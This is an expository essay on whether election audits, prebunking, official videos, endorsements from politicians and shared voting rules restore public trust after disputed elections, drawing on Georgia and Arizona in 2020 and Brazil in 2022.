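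The focus groups and survey showed that people dislike the word "risk". Verified Voting's *Risk-Limiting Audit (RLA) Messaging Guide for Election Officials* (2024) therefore recommends calling the audit a "check", leaving statistics out of messages to the general public, and publishing the sample size and risk limit separately for journalists and experts. This is sensible in a quiet election, but in a disputed one a critic could take the sample size from the technical file and present it as something officials had hidden. An election office would be safer stating the sample size in its public messages and explaining who chose it. Most participants in the Danish study said they would be more confident if the number came from an openly available scientific paper, independent experts or an agreement among all the parties.

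### Georgia's hand count of 2020

Georgia's first risk-limiting audit of a presidential contest became a full hand count because Biden led Trump by only about 0.3 percentage points. Between 11 and 19 November 2020, workers in all 159 counties sorted and counted about five million ballots, so nobody could complain that the audit relied on a small sample.

VotingWorks' *Risk-Limiting Audit Report* (2020) gives Biden 2,475,141 votes and Trump 2,462,857, a lead of 12,284. The statewide total differed from the machine count by 0.1053%, about 5,300 votes, but the difference affected the two candidates almost equally, so Biden's lead changed by only 496 votes. The largest change in any county's margin was 0.73%.

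The hand count also exposed real mistakes. Biden led by about 14,000 votes when it began, according to Michigan Public (2020). Much of the later drop in his lead came from ballots that a few counties had left out of their original totals, including more than 2,500 in Floyd County. Officials added these ballots to the machine count before certification.

Trump's campaign did not accept the result. NTD, a news outlet sympathetic to Trump, quoted the campaign's reply that the state had "simply recounted all of its illegal ballots" and should have matched signatures. The dispute had shifted from how machines counted the ballots to who had cast them, which a hand count can't test.

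Polls from the following weeks give no sign that the count settled the matter for Trump's voters:

- In surveys for the Center for Election Innovation & Research's *New Poll of Georgia Voters Shows Only Modest Drop in Voter Confidence*, the share of Georgia Republicans who were confident that their own vote would count as intended fell from 93% in October 2020 to 71% in January 2021. Among all voters surveyed, it fell from 91% to 83%.
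- 11Alive's *Poll shows Georgia Republicans increasingly see election as rigged* compares two polls taken after the hand count. The share of Republicans who believed that Trump had really won rose from 65% around the start of December to 73% just before Christmas.
- In early January, roughly 9 in 10 people who voted for the Republicans in the state's Senate runoffs lacked confidence in the November count, according to The Associated Press.

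Nearly three years after the 2020 election, 61% of likely Republican primary voters still told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that there had been widespread fraud. In May 2026, about three in four supported the FBI's seizure of Fulton County's 2020 ballots, according to the newspaper's *Georgians, even many Republicans, oppose a federal election takeover* (2026).

These polls don't prove that the hand count was useless. The October and January surveys covered different groups of voters, and between them Trump lost and spent two months alleging fraud. Confidence might have fallen further without the hand count, but no poll can show whether it would have, because every voter in Georgia lived through the same events, leaving no comparison group.

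Confidence rose much more clearly after Trump's victory in 2024. Niesse (2024), in *UGA poll shows Democrats lost trust in elections with 2024 losses*, reports that 92% of Georgia voters were confident that officials had counted their ballots as intended, up from 78% after the 2020 election. The rise was largest among Republicans, as the winner effect would predict. Georgia audited the presidential contest in both elections.

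### The Maricopa County review

Arizona's Republican state senate majority, which doubted the 2020 result, hired Cyber Ninjas, a cybersecurity company with no experience of auditing elections, to recount about 2.1 million ballots from Maricopa County. The company's September 2021 report gave Biden 99 more votes than the official count and Trump 261 fewer, which widened Biden's lead by 360. Observers had criticised the company for changing its procedures during the count, so the exact figures deserve little trust.

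The report called tens of thousands of ballots questionable, largely after comparing voter records with a commercial address database, so Gerenday's statement that it found no evidence of fraud is too simple. The county investigated and found fewer than 100 ballots that might have been improper. Someone who wanted to keep believing in fraud could ignore the recount and cite the tens of thousands of questionable ballots instead.

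The recount should have been unusually persuasive, because Trump's allies had hired the firm that ran it, and the firm had no obvious motive to favour Biden. But Republican opinion barely moved nationally. NPR's *6 in 10 Americans say U.S. democracy is in crisis* (2022) reports that fewer than half of Republicans were willing to accept the 2020 result in January 2022, almost the same share as a year earlier, and that two-thirds agreed that fraud had helped Biden win. A national poll is a poor way to measure the effect of one county's review. Many of those Republicans may never have heard that the recount favoured Biden, since the senators who had ordered the review had little reason to publicise that result.

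### From a survey to a real defeat

The experiments show that information about an audit can raise confidence slightly, for a short time, in an election that is imaginary or far away. Participants answered within minutes and heard no opposing argument, whereas in Georgia and Arizona a candidate whom many voters trusted told them for months that the election had been stolen.

In the survey by Jaffe and colleagues, respondents who thought election fraud was very common scored 0.73 lower on confidence in the winner than those who thought it almost never happened. The most effective version of the audit news raised the score of respondents who already believed in fraud by only about 0.11.

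RightCount (2026), an advocacy group, got a more hopeful result when it tested messages on Georgia voters before the midterms. Confidence in the state's voting and counting rose from 70% to 75% after people read the messages, and those stressing accuracy worked best. Among people who believed there had been fraud in 2020, net confidence rose by 18 points. But respondents answered the same question again immediately after reading messages designed to reassure them, and before they knew whether their side had lost the election.

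Such messages have done worse outside surveys. Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust* describes a field experiment that Thad Kousser and colleagues conducted during the 2024 election. A public information campaign aimed at conservative voters in Texas did not raise their general confidence in elections or change their beliefs about how often noncitizens vote, though it may have slightly raised their trust in voting by mail. People in a survey have to look at the message, but voters at home can throw away a leaflet or scroll past an advertisement.

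A better test would be to send audit results to randomly chosen voters on the losing side soon after a disputed election, then interview them weeks later. Apparently nobody has published such a study, so the discouraging polls from Georgia remain the closest evidence about committed disbelievers.

### When an audit lowers confidence

News of an audit can be evidence that something went wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 contest in 100 has a serious problem, and that officials order a special audit in half of those contests and in 5% of the rest. A voter who hears only that officials have ordered one should raise her estimate of a problem from 1% to about 9%. If the law requires an audit of every contest, her estimate should stay at 1%. Officials therefore have good reason to make audits routine and to announce them before anyone knows who won.

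In the experiment by Jaffe and colleagues, hearing about an ordinary audit did not measurably lower confidence. But in Gerenday's survey experiment, from around the time of the Arizona review, partisan audits lowered confidence among Democrats and among people whose candidate had won. Nonpartisan audits seemed to lower it too, but those drops could be due to chance. Gerenday concludes that some voters had learned from the Arizona review to see an audit as the losing side's way of overturning an election. If so, one badly run review can make honest audits in other states less reassuring.

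An audit also leaves a record of every discrepancy, which someone can later use to question the election. NPR (2026) reports that the FBI's affidavit for the Fulton County search listed five alleged defects in the 2020 election, including inconsistent vote counts during the hand count. NPR reviewed the state's investigative files and found that state investigators had partially substantiated only one of the five, the double scanning of some batches during the later machine recount. The investigators had concluded that the double scanning didn't affect the accuracy of the results.

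People counting five million ballots by hand will make mistakes, so every large hand count will produce discrepancies like these. Hiding them would probably do more harm than publishing them, since keeping results from the public was the least popular option in the conjoint experiment. An election office can publish each discrepancy with its effect on the margin. For Georgia as a whole, that would have meant reporting the 496-vote change in the margin alongside Biden's remaining lead of 12,284 votes.

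## What else restores trust after a disputed election

Few voters read audit reports, however well officials present them. Researchers have therefore tested other ways of raising confidence, including AI-written rebuttals, videos from election offices and statements by politicians whose side lost. Most of the gains were small, and only some researchers checked whether the gains lasted.

### Prebunking

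Prebunking warns people about a false claim before they encounter it and explains why it is false. In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could write these warnings. They surveyed 5,432 registered voters between 24 October and 4 November 2024. A randomly chosen group received rebuttals, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, of rumors about either noncitizen voting or errors in voter rolls. The others received AI-written material on more neutral subjects, such as planning when to vote. About nine in ten people discussed the material with a chatbot, and the rest read it as an article.

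Everyone then read two published articles that made the false claims, such as that thousands of noncitizens had voted in Nevada. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated their agreement with the claims and their confidence in the national count. The researchers interviewed 4,385 of them again between 11 and 15 November, after Trump had won. The table shows how much prebunking changed the ratings. A dagger marks a change that could be due to chance.

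| Group | Belief in the rumours, immediately | Belief in the rumours, after the election | Confidence in the count, immediately | Confidence in the count, after the election |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −0.32 | −0.20 | +0.16 | +0.08† |
| Democrats | −0.29 | −0.07† | +0.11† | +0.09† |
| Independents | −0.30 | −0.35 | +0.14† | +0.07† |
| Republicans | −0.31 | −0.19† | +0.25 | +0.06† |

These effects are small compared with the gap between the parties, since Republicans' belief in the rumours began about 4.5 points higher than Democrats'. But the rebuttals were enough to cancel the immediate effect of the false articles. Belief rose by 0.19 among people who had read neutral material and fell by 0.13 among those who had read the rebuttals.

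Prebunking had no detectable effect on confidence after the election, but the estimate is too imprecise to show whether the original gain disappeared or persisted in full. Trump's victory moved Republicans' confidence by about a full point relative to other voters', which makes a difference of a tenth of a point hard to detect.

People who received rebuttals about one topic also became less likely to believe rumours about the other, by 0.48 points immediately and 0.44 after the election. Oddly, this effect was larger than the effect on the rumours they had read about. Perhaps the false articles had made people more inclined to believe the rumours they described.

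Articles reduced belief in the rumours about as much as chatbots did, although only 624 people were assigned to articles, too few to reveal a small difference. An office with little money could reasonably start with a web page. *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (2024) reports an experiment with 4,293 registered voters in which fully automated messages worked as well as ones that people had reviewed, so an office could answer a new rumour within minutes. But persuasive messages can still contain errors, and half of the chatbots' answers did in the Brennan Center's tests, so someone should check each message before it goes out.

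### Whether the warning helps

*Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility* (Carey, Fogarty and colleagues, 2025) compared prebunking with statements from people speaking against their own side's interest. Before the 2022 midterms, the researchers randomly assigned 3,772 Americans to read one of three sets of articles. One set described Republican judges, governors and other officials who had rejected Trump's claims about 2020. The prebunking set warned of false rumours and explained safeguards, such as those for drop boxes. The control set covered unrelated subjects like hiking and sauces.

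Of the people who read the neutral articles, 71.8% said Biden was the rightful winner in 2020, compared with 76.1% of those who read the Republican statements and 75.4% of those who received prebunking. The differences were larger among Republicans, of whom 32.5% accepted Biden's victory after the neutral articles, 43.8% after the statements and 38.5% after prebunking. In December, prebunking still reduced belief that fraud had been common in 2020, while most effects of the Republican statements were no longer detectable. However, none of the later effects differed measurably from the first ones, so this is weak evidence that the effects of prebunking last longer.

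In January 2023 the same researchers removed the warning from some people's articles and left only the facts about election security. Among Republicans, 41.3% of those who read neutral articles believed a set of false statements about elections, compared with 24.4% of those who read the facts with the warning and 19.7% of those who read the facts alone. Brian Fogarty, one of the researchers, said in the Lucy Institute's *‘Prebunking’ false election claims may boost trust in elections* that people who hear they might be misled "can become more skeptical of the message itself". An election office is probably better off explaining how it protects drop boxes than warning people to expect lies about them.

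In that experiment, correcting false beliefs did little for overall confidence. About 87% of people in every group were confident in the 2022 election. *The Narrow Reach of Targeted Corrections* (Carey, Chun and colleagues, 2024) similarly found that debunking fraud claims about Arizona's 2022 election for governor changed what people believed about those claims but not their general confidence in elections.

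### A much longer course

One possible explanation is that a few short articles are not enough. Stagnaro, Amsalem and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans’ Beliefs in Election Integrity*, gave conservative Republicans far more material in the four days before the 2024 election. Of the 871 participants, one group worked through about 24 modules on subjects such as chain of custody and noncitizen voting, with an AI tutor to explain them. The modules rebutted false fraud claims from both parties. The other group took a course on the three branches of government in the same format. Both groups had an incentive to learn the facts, but none to change their minds.

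On a scale from 0 to 100, the election course raised general confidence in American elections by 9.6 points, and by 14.7 points among people who had started below the midpoint. Confidence in the 2020 election rose by 10.9 points overall and 15.2 points in the low-confidence group. In the experiment by Linegar and colleagues, prebunking raised Republicans' confidence by the equivalent of about 2.5 points, though the questions were different. Participants in the course with more political knowledge changed their views most, which is encouraging because better-informed Trump voters had been especially likely to believe in fraud in 2020.

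The effects were still present two weeks later. By then Trump had won, which should have raised confidence in both groups, so his victory doesn't explain the difference between them. But nobody knows whether the effects would have persisted if Trump had lost and alleged fraud every day.

Few voters would complete 24 modules in their spare time. The course might be more practical for people who already have to attend training, such as party poll watchers and new county board members, whose beliefs can matter a great deal during a dispute.

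### Videos from election offices

Officials can reach far more people with a short video. For *Can Official Messaging on Trust in Elections Break Through Partisan Polarization?* (2025), Gaudette, Hill and colleagues worked with election offices in Texas, Georgia, Colorado and Los Angeles County to test videos that the offices were using or had helped to choose. They surveyed 8,338 people between 17 and 27 November 2022, soon after the midterms. In each place, some people watched a local election video and others watched a car advertisement.

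The election videos raised trust in the state's own elections by an average of 0.12 points on a four-point scale, about a fifth of the gap between Democrats and Republicans. The effect ranged from 0.07 points in Los Angeles County to 0.21 in Texas, where one of the videos was a Fox News interview with the secretary of state.

A second experiment used videos from Virginia and from Maricopa County, Arizona. Watching one of them raised the share of people who trusted elections in other states by 2.3 percentage points, according to Gaudette, Hill and colleagues' *After The 2022 Midterms, Do Americans Trust Elections?* The videos did not significantly change trust in elections in viewers' own states, which was mainly what the local videos had changed. This difference suggests that viewers were not just trying to please the researchers, since they would then probably have given more trusting answers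 to every question. The effects did not differ significantly by party.

Videos about other states may be more useful than videos about viewers' own. In the same survey, 63% of Republicans trusted elections in their own state, but only 41% trusted those elsewhere. Jennifer Gaudette described a later test of videos about other states to Grossmann (2026) in *Can we improve trust in elections if the losers don't concede?* Californians trusted Texas elections more after watching a video about how Texas protects them, and Texans responded similarly to a video about California. Trust rose among Democrats, Republicans and independents.

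Gaudette said two facts were especially persuasive: voting machines are not connected to the internet, and both parties oversee the count. In one of the least effective videos, a former Colorado secretary of state and the current one, a Republican and a Democrat, agreed that elections were secure without explaining why. Expensive production didn't help much either. A video Gaudette recorded in her car, explaining the facts, worked as well as a comedy sketch from Wisconsin with a Darth Vader character. A plain video of Maricopa County's machines worked slightly better than both.

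She also recommends explaining delays before they happen. In another experiment, people who learned in advance why the count would be slow lost much less trust when the delay came. Explaining this costs an election office almost nothing, and it addresses suspicion when late mail ballots change who is ahead.

The 2022 experiments did not measure how long the gains lasted. In the later UC San Diego test of official videos, conducted before the 2024 election, the gain disappeared within a week. Officials would therefore need to repeat their messages, and the most useful time is probably the week after election day, when people are deciding whether to believe the result.

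The videos did not increase people's intention to vote, although the election offices had hoped they would. Distrust may deter fewer people from voting than officials fear. Gaudette and colleagues found that 66% of people who distrusted the election system said they had voted in the 2022 midterms, compared with 81% of those who trusted it. Other differences between the groups, such as education, may explain part of that gap.

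The hardest part of restoring trust may be reaching people at all. In *Inattention and Differential Exposure*, Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues used surveys and records of online behaviour from around the 2020 and 2022 elections. They found that few Americans get their online news from only one side, but that journalism questioning fraud claims often fails to reach the public. The Texas campaign that failed to raise conservatives' trust in 2024 may have had the same problem.

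### Politicians on the losing side

Voters who distrust officials may still listen to politicians from their own party. Clayton and Willer (2023), in *Endorsements from Republican politicians can increase confidence in U.S. elections*, showed Republican voters real messages from politicians who defended the 2020 result. Messages from Republicans raised confidence in that result and in elections generally, compared with a neutral text or similar messages from Democrats. The Republican messages seem to have worked by changing what voters thought Republican leaders believed. They did not significantly reduce support for the Republican Party, so speaking up may be less risky for politicians than they think.

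*Null Effects of Pro-Democracy Speeches by U.S. Republicans* (Wuttke, Sichart and Foos, 2024) tested two other Republican messages, speeches made soon after the attack on the Capitol by Arnold Schwarzenegger and the Senate leader Mitch McConnell. Commentators had admired both, but the study found no effect on Republican voters' commitment to democratic norms. The speeches dealt mainly with democracy and the peaceful transfer of power, which may explain why their results differed from those of messages that defended the 2020 result itself. The experiment was also fairly small, with about 160 people watching each speech, so it could easily have missed an effect below a quarter of a standard deviation. Most effects in this field are smaller than that.

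A concession by the losing candidate should be the strongest endorsement of the result, because the candidate has the most to gain from a successful challenge. Suppose the voter from the earlier example, whose suspicion of rigging rose to 50% when her side lost, thinks her candidate would concede after 90% of honest defeats but only 10% of stolen ones. A concession should then lower her suspicion to 10%, and a refusal should raise it to 90%. If she thinks he would refuse to concede any defeat, honest or stolen, his refusal should leave her suspicion at 50%. In practice, though, the voters who trust such a candidate most are the least likely to believe he would refuse to concede an honest defeat.

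Researchers can't randomly assign real concessions, so the evidence for their effect on trust is indirect. *Communicating with Voters to Build Trust in the U.S. Election System*, by Bergeron-Boutin, Clayton and colleagues, concludes that losing voters' confidence can recover as time passes and their own leaders affirm the result, but can stay low when leaders encourage distrust. A concession doesn't prevent the initial fall in trust. Kamala Harris conceded the day after the 2024 election, but Gaudette told Grossmann that Democrats' trust still dropped substantially.

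Belief in fraud can also weaken without a concession. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues cite polls that asked Republicans why they thought Biden had not legitimately won in 2020. By 2023, the share who cited solid evidence fell from 54% to 33%, while the share who cited only suspicion doubled to 30%. These people still rejected the result, but a suspicion may be easier to change than a belief that there is solid evidence of fraud.

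### Rules that both sides accept

People may distrust a result because they dislike the rules, even if nobody alleges fraud. In the month before the 2024 election, 15,000 Americans gave their opinions of common voting rules and then each rated their confidence in five invented elections. The researcher randomly varied whether voters had to show photo ID and whether they could vote early or by mail. Some people read that Democrats led the state, some that Republicans did, and some read nothing about party.

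A photo ID requirement raised confidence more than any other rule among Democrats, Republicans and unaffiliated voters. It raised Republicans' confidence roughly ten times as much as learning that their own party led the state, and Democrats' roughly three times as much. Conducting the whole election by mail lowered average confidence in all three groups. The descriptions contained little besides the rules, so the effects are probably smaller in a real election, where candidates also argue about other issues.

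Surveys after elections since 2008 found that people were more confident in their state's count when they agreed with its voting rules. The surveys covered four rules: photo ID, all-mail voting, automatic registration and same-day registration. Unaffiliated voters who agreed with their state on all four were 21 percentage points more likely to be confident in the count than those who agreed on none. The difference was 15 points for Republicans and 5 for Democrats. For Republicans, winning mattered more than agreeing with the rules. Their confidence was 32 points higher in states that their presidential candidate had won. People lost more confidence when their state used a rule they opposed than they gained when it used one they liked.

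American states have been moving away from shared voting rules. In 1996 a state's rules had almost no relationship to its current partisan leaning, but by 2024 the correlation was 0.69. A close presidential election can therefore depend on states whose rules the losing side especially dislikes.

Requiring photo ID could be a reasonable part of a political compromise, particularly if the state gives free ID to everyone who lacks it. But an ID requirement doesn't check the count, and without free ID it can turn away eligible voters. Most voters in both parties also support paper records of votes. Paper records are an unusually good subject for agreement because they can reassure people and officials can use them to correct a wrong result.

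### Brazil after 2022

In 2022, Brazil had to settle a close, bitterly disputed election without paper ballots. Each voting machine prints its totals and officials publish them online, so outsiders can check the addition, but not whether the machine recorded each vote correctly. Jair Bolsonaro, the incumbent president, was behind in the polls and repeatedly claimed without evidence that the machines were insecure.

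On 30 October 2022, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva beat Jair Bolsonaro by 50.9% to 49.1%. The electoral court announced the winner about three hours after the polls closed. The president of the Chamber of Deputies, an ally of Bolsonaro, recognised the result that night, as did many foreign governments. Bolsonaro stayed silent for almost two days and then spoke without conceding, but his chief of staff said the transition would begin.

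In November 2022, Bolsonaro's party asked the court to discard the runoff votes from more than half of the machines. The same machines had recorded the party's own gains in Congress four weeks earlier, and the court told the party to include that first round in its complaint. When the party didn't, the court rejected the request and fined it 22.9 million reais. Carey and colleagues recount that a Defence Ministry report found no support for Bolsonaro's fraud claims. On 8 January 2023, a week after Lula took office, Bolsonaro's supporters stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace.

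Security forces regained control within hours, and courts later convicted hundreds of the attackers. In June 2023 the electoral court barred Bolsonaro from office until 2030 for attacking the voting system at a meeting with foreign ambassadors. In September 2025 a Supreme Court panel sentenced him to more than 27 years in prison for plotting a coup.

The quick recognition kept the elected president in office, but it did not persuade the losing side. Carey and colleagues surveyed 2,949 Brazilians in February 2023. Among people who read only non-political articles, 56.6% were confident in the 2022 election, compared with 20.0% of the third of that group who felt warmest towards Bolsonaro. The sample was better educated and richer than the country, so the national figures may differ.

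Some participants instead read statements accepting the result, mostly from Bolsonaro's allies, including his son. Others read the electoral court's explanations of how it protects elections. Confidence among Bolsonaro's warmest supporters rose to 28.5% with the statements and 28.2% with the explanations. The explanations reduced belief in fraud more consistently than the statements did. The researchers did not check whether any of these effects lasted.

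Punishing Bolsonaro for attacking Brazil's elections may discourage future politicians from doing the same, but it could also deepen distrust among his supporters. The electoral court that punished him also runs the elections and judges complaints about them. A sceptic who thinks the court is biased has no paper ballots to check instead.

### Reassuring people about a flawed election

All these methods could also raise confidence in an election that doesn't deserve it. In 2018 a Republican candidate led by 905 votes in North Carolina's ninth congressional district. The state board refused to certify the result and ordered a new election after investigators found that an operative working for his campaign had run an illegal absentee-ballot scheme. A voter who had just seen a video about the state's safeguards might have dismissed the first reports. Venezuela's electoral council could also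 have used such a video to reassure voters in 2024.

Democratic Erosion's *Correcting U.S. Election Misinformation What Works* (2024) reviews tests of nine interventions and concludes that corrections don't make people distrust truthful information. But the experiments described here did not show people a true report of fraud. Carey and colleagues tested whether prebunking helped people recognise true statements, using statements that the prebunking messages supported. Linegar and colleagues found that people became more sceptical of rumours they had received no facts about. This scepticism helps when the rumours are false, but it could also make people too slow to believe a real whistleblower.

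Too much confidence among the winners can also do harm, because people who are satisfied with an election have little reason to fund repairs to the system. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues note that after Trump won in 2016, Republicans were 30 percentage points less likely than Democrats to say that foreign countries had tried to influence the election, although American intelligence agencies agreed that such a campaign had occurred.

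Voters are sometimes more persuaded by weaker evidence. They find it reassuring that voting machines are offline, but many are unconvinced by a hand check of a few hundred randomly chosen ballots, which is much stronger evidence.

Officials should try to make public confidence follow the evidence, even when the evidence reveals problems. Before an election, they can explain which checks they will make and what they will do if one fails. Afterwards, they can report what the checks found, including how many ballots are unexplained and how that number compares with the margin of victory. Unlike an announcement that elections are secure, which any office can make, such a report can come from an honest office only if the checks took place.

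Researchers could test messages by the same standard. They could describe a well-run election to some people and a badly run one to others, then show half of each group the same message. A good message would raise confidence in the well-run election but not in the badly run one. A message that raised confidence equally in both would be propaganda, even if every fact in it were true.
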